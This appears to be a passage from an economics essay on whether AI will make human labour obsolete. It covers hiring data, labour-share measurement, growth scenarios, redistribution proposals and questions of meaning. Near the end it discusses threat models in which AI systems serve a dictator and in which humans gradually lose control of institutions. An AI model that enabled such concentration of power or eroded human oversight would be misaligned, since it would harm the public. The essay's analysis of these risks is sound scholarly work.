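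Other research suggests that AI may not be the cause of the fall in junior hiring. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab cites Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who found similar age patterns in Denmark but no link between those patterns and whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that exposure to remote work could explain the fall in AI-exposed jobs. The same occupations are often suited to both remote work and AI, such as programming, which can be done from home and involves the kind of work that a language model can do.

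Evidence from France and Canada adds to the doubt. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total employment in those occupations. This could happen if firms hired fewer beginners and kept their existing staff. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure. That looks more like a generally weak job market for young workers, although the American payroll data show growth for young people in the least exposed jobs.

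Even if AI caused the whole American gap, the young people affected would not necessarily be obsolete, since some could find other work. AI may also create demand for workers. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that demand for freelance work was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. So far, the employment data support the claim that AI is changing who gets hired more strongly than the claim that employers need fewer people overall.

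### Growth is still within its normal range

In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in American nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher than a year before. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, that growth rate was at the low end of the range for the past two years. The whole economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the same quarter. The Foundation for American Innovation had calculated that even 5 percent in a single quarter would be within the country's normal range.

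Part of the growth comes from building AI rather than using it. The economist Jason Furman estimated in November 2026 that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3 percent. The effect is small for such a large investment boom because most of the money is spent on imports. If a company spends $10 billion on a data centre and $7 billion of that buys imported chips, GDP rises by only $3 billion. Furman's estimate rises to about 0.6 percent when it includes the effect of the accompanying stock market boom.

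A construction boom can happen without a singularity, as it did when the United States built its railways. Growth can keep accelerating only if the machines raise output once they are running. Furman calls the signs of such productivity gains "debatable and not large".

### Why 49.6 percent is not a fall from 60

American employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, the International Business Times reported in December. The year is on track to be the first below 50 percent since records began in 1929. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) takes 60 percent as the conventional value for America's labour share. The difference between the two figures does not by itself show that workers have lost a sixth of their share.

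However, the two figures measure different things. Employee pay leaves out what self-employed people earn from their work, which economists usually estimate and add to the labour share. Gross domestic income also includes taxes on production and sales, which go to neither workers nor owners. Many labour shares, including Jones and Tonetti's figure of 58 percent for 2023, cover only private business, so they leave out items such as the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves.

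Suppose a country has an income of £100, of which £50 is employee pay, £5 is what self-employed people earn for their work and £7 is taxes on production. Labour's share of income is 50 percent if we count only employee pay. In the same economy, it is 55 / 93, or 59 percent, if we also count the self-employed as workers and leave out the taxes.

The 49.6 percent figure should therefore be compared with earlier values of the same series. Automation would produce a record low, but so could a slow decline that began long before modern AI. Korinek and colleagues cite an estimate that the American labour share fell by slightly more than four percentage points over the four decades after 1980. A fall of that size within a few years would be much stronger evidence that AI was responsible.

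### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

In 2021 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a more systematic way to look for a growth singularity. He defined it as a boundary in information technology and AI after which economic growth rises rapidly. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) lists the six signs he looked for:

- Capital substitutes easily for labour, with an elasticity of substitution above 1.
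- Productivity growth rises.
- Capital's share of income rises.
- The stock of capital grows faster than output, perhaps at an accelerating rate.
- Information technology becomes a larger part of capital.
- More and more productivity growth escapes the official statistics.

The other signs depend on the first, because if machines cannot easily substitute for people, the tasks that machines do poorly hold back growth. Nordhaus concluded at the time that "the economic singularity is not near".

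The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now tracks three of the six. It omits substitutability because timely estimates are hard to maintain, and unrecorded productivity because official accounts by definition do not contain it. The ratio of capital to output could move either way. It might rise while firms were installing machines, then fall once each machine produced more. The lab has added other indicators to make 12 in all. These are some of the main readings from July 2026:

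| Indicator | Reading | Evidence of transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Around its historical average | Neutral |
| Productivity growth | No break from recent levels | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income | Still rising, as it has for years | Strong |
| Information equipment as a share of all business equipment | Back to its level of the early 2000s | Mild |
| Real interest rates | High, but not clearly outside the past range | Mild |
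| Growth in electricity generation | Slightly above its historical average | Mild |

The indicators include interest rates because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher rates. Of the 12 indicators, six were neutral, four gave mild evidence of a transformation and two gave strong evidence. In May, the lab had counted seven as neutral, three as mild and two as strong. It sees no decisive evidence of a transformation.

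The lab uses each indicator's history up to 2019 to simulate what might have happened without a transformation. A current value above 95 percent of the simulations counts as strong evidence of a transformation, and one between the 80th and 95th percentiles counts as mild. An indicator therefore has about a one in five chance of reaching at least "mild" without a transformation, so two or three of the 12 would probably do so by luck, fewer than the six that did. But the simulations assume that each trend stopped in 2010, so an indicator that kept rising at its old rate can reach "strong". The lab reports that both of its strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, continued their earlier trends without a break.

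Another of the lab's measures bears more directly on obsolescence. It tracks how much of the money from a sale ends up with owners and how much with workers across the whole supply chain. On an Epoch AI podcast, Trammell gave the example of a $5 cup of coffee. Perhaps $1 goes to the café's staff, $1 to its owners and $3 to suppliers of beans, cups and electricity. Each supplier's revenue is also divided among its workers, owners and suppliers, and so on down the chain.

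If owners received the whole price of a product, Trammell says, its production could continue even if everyone on earth died. This is slightly overstated, because essential workers can earn almost nothing, as in the earlier power station example. The measure is more reliable when workers receive a large share, which usually means that production still needs them. For semiconductors, Trammell found that owners and workers have always split the price about evenly, although official figures appear only every five years and are out of date. In the lab's July readings, the owners' share for electronics was flat or slightly falling. The industry that would have to drive an explosion is therefore still a long way from running without people, at least in the United States. Trammell notes that warning signs might appear earlier in countries with more automated factories, such as Japan.

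### Three scenarios with the same starting point

Korinek and colleagues, writing for the Anthropic Institute in September 2026, set out three possible paths for the American economy up to 2030. They assign no probabilities to these paths, which they say are not predictions. In their model, AI affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62 percent of workers. People who lose these jobs have to look for new ones, mostly in occupations that AI does not affect, such as construction.

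| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | about 120% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Pay in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other jobs, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

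The modest scenario is close to the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effects, and the substantial scenario is close to forecasts that banks and consultants made in 2023. The extreme scenario would be unlike anything in economic history, but it would not bring mass obsolescence, since most people would still have jobs and labour would still receive 45 percent of income. Comparing this 45 percent with the 49.6 percent figure for employee pay would wrongly suggest that the extreme scenario had almost arrived.

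The model's large pay rise outside cognitive jobs depends on leaving out robots. Electricians gain in the extreme scenario because a much richer economy needs more of them and no machine competes with them. The model also cannot produce a singularity, because physical tasks limit research in it and it omits some of the feedback between research and automation. Its finding that AI adds little through new ideas is therefore almost no evidence about whether an intelligence explosion is possible.

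The effect on pay depends heavily on investment. In the extreme scenario, average pay is 9.7 percent higher than it would be without AI. It is 9.2 percent lower if capital responds only weakly to higher returns, and 30 percent higher if investors will supply any amount of capital at the usual return.

### Why small effects so far fit both a small and a large change

Korinek and colleagues say that the muted effects to date could mean either that AI's economic impact will stay small or that the economy is at the very beginning of a much larger change. They estimate that in mid-2026 AI could help with about 14 percent of tasks and that people used it for about a tenth of that work, or about 1.4 percent of all work. Even if AI makes that work 35 to 57 percent more productive, productivity in the whole economy rises by only about 0.3 percent, or roughly four months of ordinary growth. Normal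 revisions to the statistics could hide a change of that size, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

In the modest scenario, the use of AI doubles about every 28 months on average and reaches 4 percent of tasks by the start of 2030. In the extreme scenario, it doubles every nine or ten months. By mid-2027, the model's curves reach about 2 percent of tasks in the modest scenario and 4.5 percent in the extreme one, a difference that would still be hard to see in figures for output or pay. Almost all of the difference between the scenarios comes after 2027.

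Direct measures of AI use and its effects should distinguish between the two explanations sooner than GDP will. These include the share of tasks that people do with AI, how often they hand over the whole task, how much time they save and how long displaced workers take to find new jobs. Evidence on use is mixed. About 18 percent of American firms used AI in late 2025, and firms expect to use it more, but the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that some recent surveys show AI use at work falling.

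A low unemployment rate is reassuring only if pay is also holding up. In the extreme scenario, if pay adjusted immediately, only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed in 2030, a smaller share than today, but cognitive workers' pay would be 42 percent lower than without AI. If pay adjusted very slowly, it would be slightly higher than without AI, but 24 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed.

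### What forecasters expect

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 and put their answers into the model. The typical result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP in 2030 about 8.6 percent higher than without AI. But opinions varied widely. About 30 percent of respondents expected AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it, while 49 percent expected it to cut the time by at least half. And 39 percent expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by 2030, while 40 percent said it never would.

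In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute polled experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests). It asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens this century. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

The question assumes that the milestone will be reached, so someone who thinks there is a good chance it never will be could still answer 2050. AI would not reach the milestone while top professionals still outperformed it in even one occupation. The milestone also excludes physical work, so reaching it would not amount to full automation. The institute polled its panel before the best published score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 4 percent to 41 percent, and some members might now give earlier dates.

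In a separate 2026 study led by the institute's Ezra Karger, economists and AI experts expected major progress in AI but "no dramatic break from economic trends" in the United States, according to the summary in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment*. They expected GDP to grow at about today's rate and the share of people in the labour force to decline moderately.

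Karger and colleagues also asked respondents what would happen if AI capabilities improved extremely rapidly by 2030. Respondents expected annual growth of 3.5 percent by 2050, up from 2.4 percent in 2025 but far below the 15 percent that Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario reaches by 2030. They also expected 55 percent of adults to be in the labour force, with roughly 10 million fewer jobs, and the richest tenth to own 80 percent of wealth. This would be a serious loss of work, but not a growth singularity or the obsolescence of most people.

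Differences over how capable AI will become explain little of this disagreement. The scenarios for AI progress accounted for only 5.2 percent of the variation in Karger and colleagues' forecasts. Most of the rest came from people expecting different outcomes within the same scenario, so two economists could agree on what AI will be able to do in 2030 and still disagree about its effect on growth and jobs.

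## Would people whose labour is not needed lose income, power or purpose?

If human labour became obsolete in the strict sense, everyone could stop working and total output would barely change. People would become obsolete in a further sense only if they also lost their income, power or sense of purpose, and work supports each of these in a different way.

### Sixty units of wages in an economy of 1,000

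Suppose output rises from 100 to 1,000 while labour's share falls from 60 to 6 percent. Workers earn 60 units in total before and after, and the whole increase goes to the owners of machines, land and companies. The last column shows what happens if the government takes 10 percent of output from the owners and shares it out equally.

| | Before | After | After, with the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
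| Wages | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Transfer | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| What owners keep | 40 | 940 | 840 |

The transfer is as large as the whole former economy. Each person would receive as much as the average person used to get from wages and property combined, so the payments would more than replace total wages even if wages fell to zero. Owners would still keep 21 times their old income.

Without transfers, people's income would depend on what they own. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that most income would go to the owners of capital and land, and that others would find it much harder to catch up through hard work. A person born poor today can earn a high salary with a scarce skill, but could not if machines had the skill too. Many Americans' main asset is a house, but in a June 2026 discussion with Imas and Trammell, Patel doubted that houses would gain much value from AI, because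 their value comes largely from being near other people.

Redistribution is harder if machines replace people without producing much more. If output rises only from 100 to 110 and labour's share falls from 60 to 30 percent, wages fall from 60 to 33, and restoring the lost 27 takes 35 percent of the owners' income. Trammell thinks this is possible but unlikely, because machines that could replace so many workers would probably also make the economy grow quickly. Imas worries more about slow losses than sudden ones. Governments respond when unemployment jumps by two or three points, as they did in the pandemic. American telephone operators lost their jobs gradually between 1920 and 1940, and nobody declared an emergency, though many ended up in worse-paid work.

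### Shares, cheques and taxes

Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth*, proposes a national fund that owns capital and pays dividends to every citizen, like the Alaska Permanent Fund. People could not sell their stakes, because need, bad judgement or fraud would otherwise lead some to sell and leave them with neither wages nor capital. Imas prefers ownership to a universal income, a regular government payment to everyone, because people who live on such payments depend on whoever is in power. Ownership offers some protection from this, but a government could still change the law that protects the fund.

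A fund takes years to build up, so it would do little for someone who lost a job six months after it opened. Its managers would also have to choose what to buy. Patel asked what would happen if they bought shares in Anthropic but an unknown robotics company then took over the market. Buying shares in every company solves this only if shares in the important ones are for sale. Trammell said that, excluding tiny companies, private companies make up well under 20 percent of the value of American companies, and he thought that OpenAI and Anthropic would probably list their shares soon.

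Giving people compute instead of shares creates another difficulty, because rapid progress makes last year's chips less valuable (Albrecht, 2026, *Will AI Prove Piketty Right*). A citizen with a fixed set of chips would own a shrinking part of the world's computing capacity, so the stake would also have to include a claim on new chips.

Cash payments could start much sooner. Under a negative income tax, for instance, the government tops up low incomes and reduces the payments as people earn more, which guarantees a minimum income from the day the law takes effect. But *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), an essay series on AI and political power, argues that competition between states could prevent a universal income, because a country that taxed its AI companies to pay for one might fall behind its rivals.

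If a country taxed its economy to fund cash payments, how far it fell behind a rival that did not would depend on whether the tax reduced investment or personal spending by owners of capital. Suppose two countries each reinvest half their output and grow by 20 percent a year, and one of them moves a tenth of its output from investment to cash payments. If growth is proportional to investment, its growth rate drops to 16 percent, and after 20 years its economy is about half the size of its rival's. If the money instead comes from what owners would have spent on themselves, the two countries keep growing at the same rate.

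Owners of capital are hard to tax because capital can move between countries. A tax in one country might lead companies to build their next data centre somewhere else. Trammell and Patel argued in an earlier essay that almost nothing except a worldwide tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes, could keep inequality within bounds. Albrecht objects that taxing capital would hurt workers for as long as their labour still matters, because investors would supply less equipment and each worker would produce less. This objection is strong in today's economy but weakens as labour's share of income approaches zero, because there are fewer wages left to protect.

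Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood favour a tax on consumption while labour's share of income is falling, because it does not discourage investment. The tax works badly if a few owners receive most of the income and reinvest nearly all of it. If owners spent only 5 percent of the 940 units in the example, or 47 units, a tax on their spending would have to exceed 200 percent to raise 100 units.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes taxing AI use directly. Language models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and developers usually charge by the token. A 10 percent tax would bring the government 10 cents for each dollar customers spend on use. Each country would collect the tax where the customer is, so a developer could not avoid it by moving its data centres, and a country such as Argentina could raise money without having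 an AI company of its own.

The proposal exempts AI that businesses buy from other businesses, so as not to discourage investment. This is a serious gap, because employers are the ones who replace workers with AI. A percentage tax also brings in less when prices fall, and the price of a given level of AI performance has been falling fast. Enforcement would be difficult too, since a developer could under-report its tokens and a company could run an open model on its own computers without buying any. Irwin and colleagues suggest audits by cloud companies and an international register of advanced chips, but they accept that the technical methods for this do not exist yet. Because the United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed its digital companies, they recommend that smaller countries act together.

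The problem is worst for countries that own little AI. Imas fears that rich countries will automate the production of goods they now import, which would leave poorer countries without customers. Trammell thinks such countries should prioritise investing in the AI supply chain now. If the investment returned 20 percent a year, $100 would become about $3,800 after 20 years, although a poor country has little to invest. Open models could also help. If anyone can use a model only six to nine months behind the best, most of the gains may go to users rather than producers, as they did with electricity.

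### Who would buy the output?

Some people expect owners to share their income out of self-interest, since companies need customers. Imas illustrates this with an island of 100 workers and 10 owners who live on fish and coconuts. Machines take over all the work, so the workers earn nothing and buy nothing. Each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day, so the owners buy just 200 units although the machines could produce 10,000, and the economy shrinks.

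In a numerical version, total spending is a fixed 38 units plus 90 percent of workers' income and 20 percent of owners' income. When workers receive 60 percent of all income, output is 100. If their share drops to 5 percent and cheaper goods raise the fixed spending to 40, output falls to about 52.

This simple version leaves out investment and is far too sensitive to a fall in labour's share. In the same example, a labour share just below 57 percent is enough to make output fall. By Jones and Tonetti's figures, labour's share in American private business fell by more than the three points this requires between 2000 and 2023, yet the economy grew. Imas himself thinks a contraction is unlikely. It would require owners to want nothing new and also to stop investing, which is hard to believe when new data centres are very profitable. He expects weak demand to slow growth at most.

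Companies could still find buyers if workers lost their income. Owners might spend their own income on space travel or more machines, and Drago and Laine suggest that much of the economy could eventually run without human consumers. The public therefore cannot count on companies needing to support them to keep sales up.

Owners might not need workers' savings either. Edhan and Hellman use the term "automation breakaway" for the point at which savings from machine income are enough to pay for further automation. Before that point, falling wages can slow automation because workers have less to invest. In their model, more automation can make breakaway easier to sustain even when it slightly lowers output, because it moves income from workers to the owners of artificial labour. Employers, investors and shops could therefore all stop depending on ordinary people, though not necessarily at the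 same time.

### Why do states look after their people?

Drago and Laine use the term "intelligence curse" for what they expect to happen if people's labour is no longer needed. They argue that a state serves its citizens because it can tax what they produce and because they can threaten its rulers by voting or rebelling. A state that depends on its workers' taxes gains from good schools and fair courts. If it depended on taxes from a few AI companies instead, it would have no financial reason to pay for schools, even if parents still wanted human teachers.

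The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. Such countries are a partial test of the argument, because their governments can raise money without much work from most citizens.

The share of a state's revenue that comes from natural resources does not determine how the state treats its people. Norway gets about 30 percent of its state revenue from oil and has a national fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen. The Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third of its revenue from mining, yet nearly three-quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

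Drago and Laine also quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income, slightly above $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and both had long-serving autocrats. In Oman, the number of children who died per thousand births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, it fell only from 263 to 109. These figures do not fit Irwin and colleagues' statement that most people in Oman and similar states live in abject poverty.

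Political pressure explains much of the difference. Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil. A study cited by Drago and Laine found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but states that were already quite democratic did not. In autocracies, Eibl and Hertog found that credible threats of revolt pushed rulers to build welfare states, as in Oman. The evidence from resource-rich states therefore supports a weaker claim than the intelligence curse. When rulers no longer need people's work, people's welfare depends on whether they can still vote the rulers out or credibly threaten revolt.

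AI could weaken that protection too, which makes the comparison with oil too optimistic. An oil-rich dictator still needs soldiers, police and officials, any of whom might refuse an order. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that AI systems aligned with a dictator could do their work. Drago and Laine add that better surveillance could expose plots early and that cheap drones could defeat an uprising. They compare this with the Bronze Age, when bronze was scarce and a small elite with chariots dominated the battlefield. Power became less concentrated after iron armed much larger armies.

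*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure because AI agents can break the law without being deterred by punishment, hackers can attack a government from far away, and automation will produce many redundant and angry citizens. The first two points are plausible, but these developments mainly help people who control capable AI systems. Angry citizens threaten a government only if they can still organise, strike or fight, and striking achieves little if their labour is not needed.

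### What pensioners show

Pensioners keep their votes and receive large public payments without working, which seems to refute the argument that people lose income and power when their labour is not needed. But pensioners have the support of workers who expect to grow old themselves and often have parents drawing a pension. They also paid taxes when they worked, so they can claim to have earned their income. A generation that had never worked could not make that claim, and might have no working majority to support it.

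A society can maintain for decades the rights of people who no longer work, as it does for pensioners. Children and many disabled people also have legal protection without doing paid work. To remove these protections, a government would have to repeal them against the wishes of voters. Economic usefulness is one source of power, but citizenship can matter more. In Gulf states such as Qatar, foreigners do most of the work but have fewer rights than citizens, whose labour the economy hardly needs.

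### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

In a 2025 paper on "gradual disempowerment", Jan Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any machine seizing power, according to Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity* (2026). In their account, competition leads companies to replace workers, AI produces more and more of what people read and watch, and officials leave decisions to AI. Each change makes the others harder to resist, and eventually institutions stop serving human interests.

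*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a reply on the Alignment Forum, accepts much of this for most people, but not all. It argues that some humans would still own the machines and receive the income from them. If AI systems reliably did what their owners wanted, heads of state and the heads of AI companies could ask them for honest warnings and agree to stop before losing control. The reply therefore considers extreme concentration of power about ten times as likely as the loss of power by all humans. It adds that a slow process would give people time to respond.

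Defenders of the theory can answer that formal ownership does not guarantee control. Britain still collects taxes in the King's name, but the King does not set the rates. However, English kings lost that power largely through civil war and revolution, so the example is weak evidence that owners could lose control quietly. The argument that owners would keep control is persuasive, but it gives little reason to think anyone else would keep their influence. The claim that most humans would become obsolete requires only that most people lose their influence, which both sides consider a real danger.

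Jedlička objects that people would fight back. He says that Kulveit and colleagues treat the public as onlookers and assume much the same path in every country, even though Europe, China and the United States have very different institutions. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 for limits on AI. Jedlička thinks today's displaced workers may be better organised, since many are highly skilled. He suggests that the expectation of a technological singularity could cause a "social singularity", a sudden break in how society works, before the technology arrives.

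Resistance is likely, but its success depends on timing. Jedlička accepts that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived. The screenwriters had bargaining power because studios still needed scripts. People who want lasting rights to machine income would therefore do better to secure them while employers still need workers and armies still need soldiers.

### Work without income and income without work

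In her 2019 chapter *Artificial Intelligence, Income, Employment, and Meaning*, the economist Betsey Stevenson separates the worry about whether society can find a stable and fair way to distribute income from the worry about whether people can find fulfilling ways to spend their time. Solving the first problem would not automatically solve the second, but it would change it a great deal, because unemployment today usually brings both.

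Some research separates the effects of work from the effects of income. In a study published in 2022, Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues gave some adults in Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh paid work and gave others the same money without work. The work improved mental wellbeing much more than the cash did, and about two-thirds of the workers were willing to continue temporarily for no pay. Most people around them had no job, so the shame of being jobless when others work is unlikely to explain the whole effect. But camp life offers few other activities, and the result may not apply to people with money, freedom and hobbies.

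The effect of retirement on unemployed people suggests that social expectations also matter. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found in 2014 that long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied with life when they reached retirement, although they had no job before or after. Retirement mainly changed their status, since nobody expects a pensioner to work. If very few people had jobs, not having one might be no more shameful than being retired is now.

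People may also need less work than they do now. Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues reported in 2019, using British survey data, that a job of eight hours a week or less brought much of the mental health benefit of employment, and that longer hours added little. An economy that needed only a fifth of today's work could in principle give most people a job of that length. It could not if the remaining tasks required rare skills, or if machines did everything more cheaply.

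In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher welcomes the loss of jobs. He argues that paid work is bad for many people and getting worse, since it limits their freedom and often gives them little security. But he worries that if machines also make the scientific discoveries and solve society's moral problems, people's efforts will no longer make much difference to the world. He compares two responses, a "cyborg utopia" in which people enhance themselves to stay useful, and a "virtual utopia" in which they pursue games, crafts and other activities for their own sake. He prefers the second, partly because the first would keep people competing with machines.

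Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers a more extreme case. It distinguishes "shallow redundancy", in which people have no need to do paid work, from "deep redundancy", in which they have no practical reason to do much else either. For example, a drug could replace exercise, and a robot might be better at looking after a child. Hobbies would lose part of their point too, since nobody would need to garden for food or health. Bostrom answers that people could still enjoy life, have rich experiences, do things for their own sake, and set themselves artificial goals, as players do in a game. Some purposes would also still require a particular person, such as keeping a promise that person made or visiting a friend who may want to see them.

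Danaher and Bostrom agree that people can live well without being useful, but they differ on what such a life would depend on. Danaher's virtual utopia needs activities with their own standards of skill, so that people can still achieve something. Bostrom gives more weight to pleasure and relationships. The evidence on unemployment cannot test either view, because it comes from societies in which most adults need jobs. It does show that money alone may not be enough, and that pointless tasks are not the only alternative to a job.

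### Usefulness and moral worth

A typewriter is obsolete when a better machine does what it was for. People are not tools for producing output, so they can be obsolete only in a particular role. Someone who is obsolete as a bookkeeper can still be a parent, a voter and a person who feels pain. Immanuel Kant distinguished between things that have a price, which an equivalent can replace, and people, who have a dignity that has no equivalent. Utilitarians reach a similar conclusion because they count a person's suffering and happiness whether or not that person has a job.

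Valuing people only by their output overlooks the purpose of an economy, which is to meet people's needs. Bread is valuable because people eat it. If a machine bakes all the bread, the baker is no longer needed to make it, but the baker's hunger matters as much as before.

One could object that fairness requires people to contribute before they take a share. Most societies already make exceptions for those who cannot contribute, and full automation would put nearly everyone in that position. Owners would also have contributed little labour, particularly if they had inherited their machines. The machines would depend on centuries of science and on writing by millions of people, most of whom own no part of them. Rewarding contribution therefore does not clearly justify leaving all the income with the owners.
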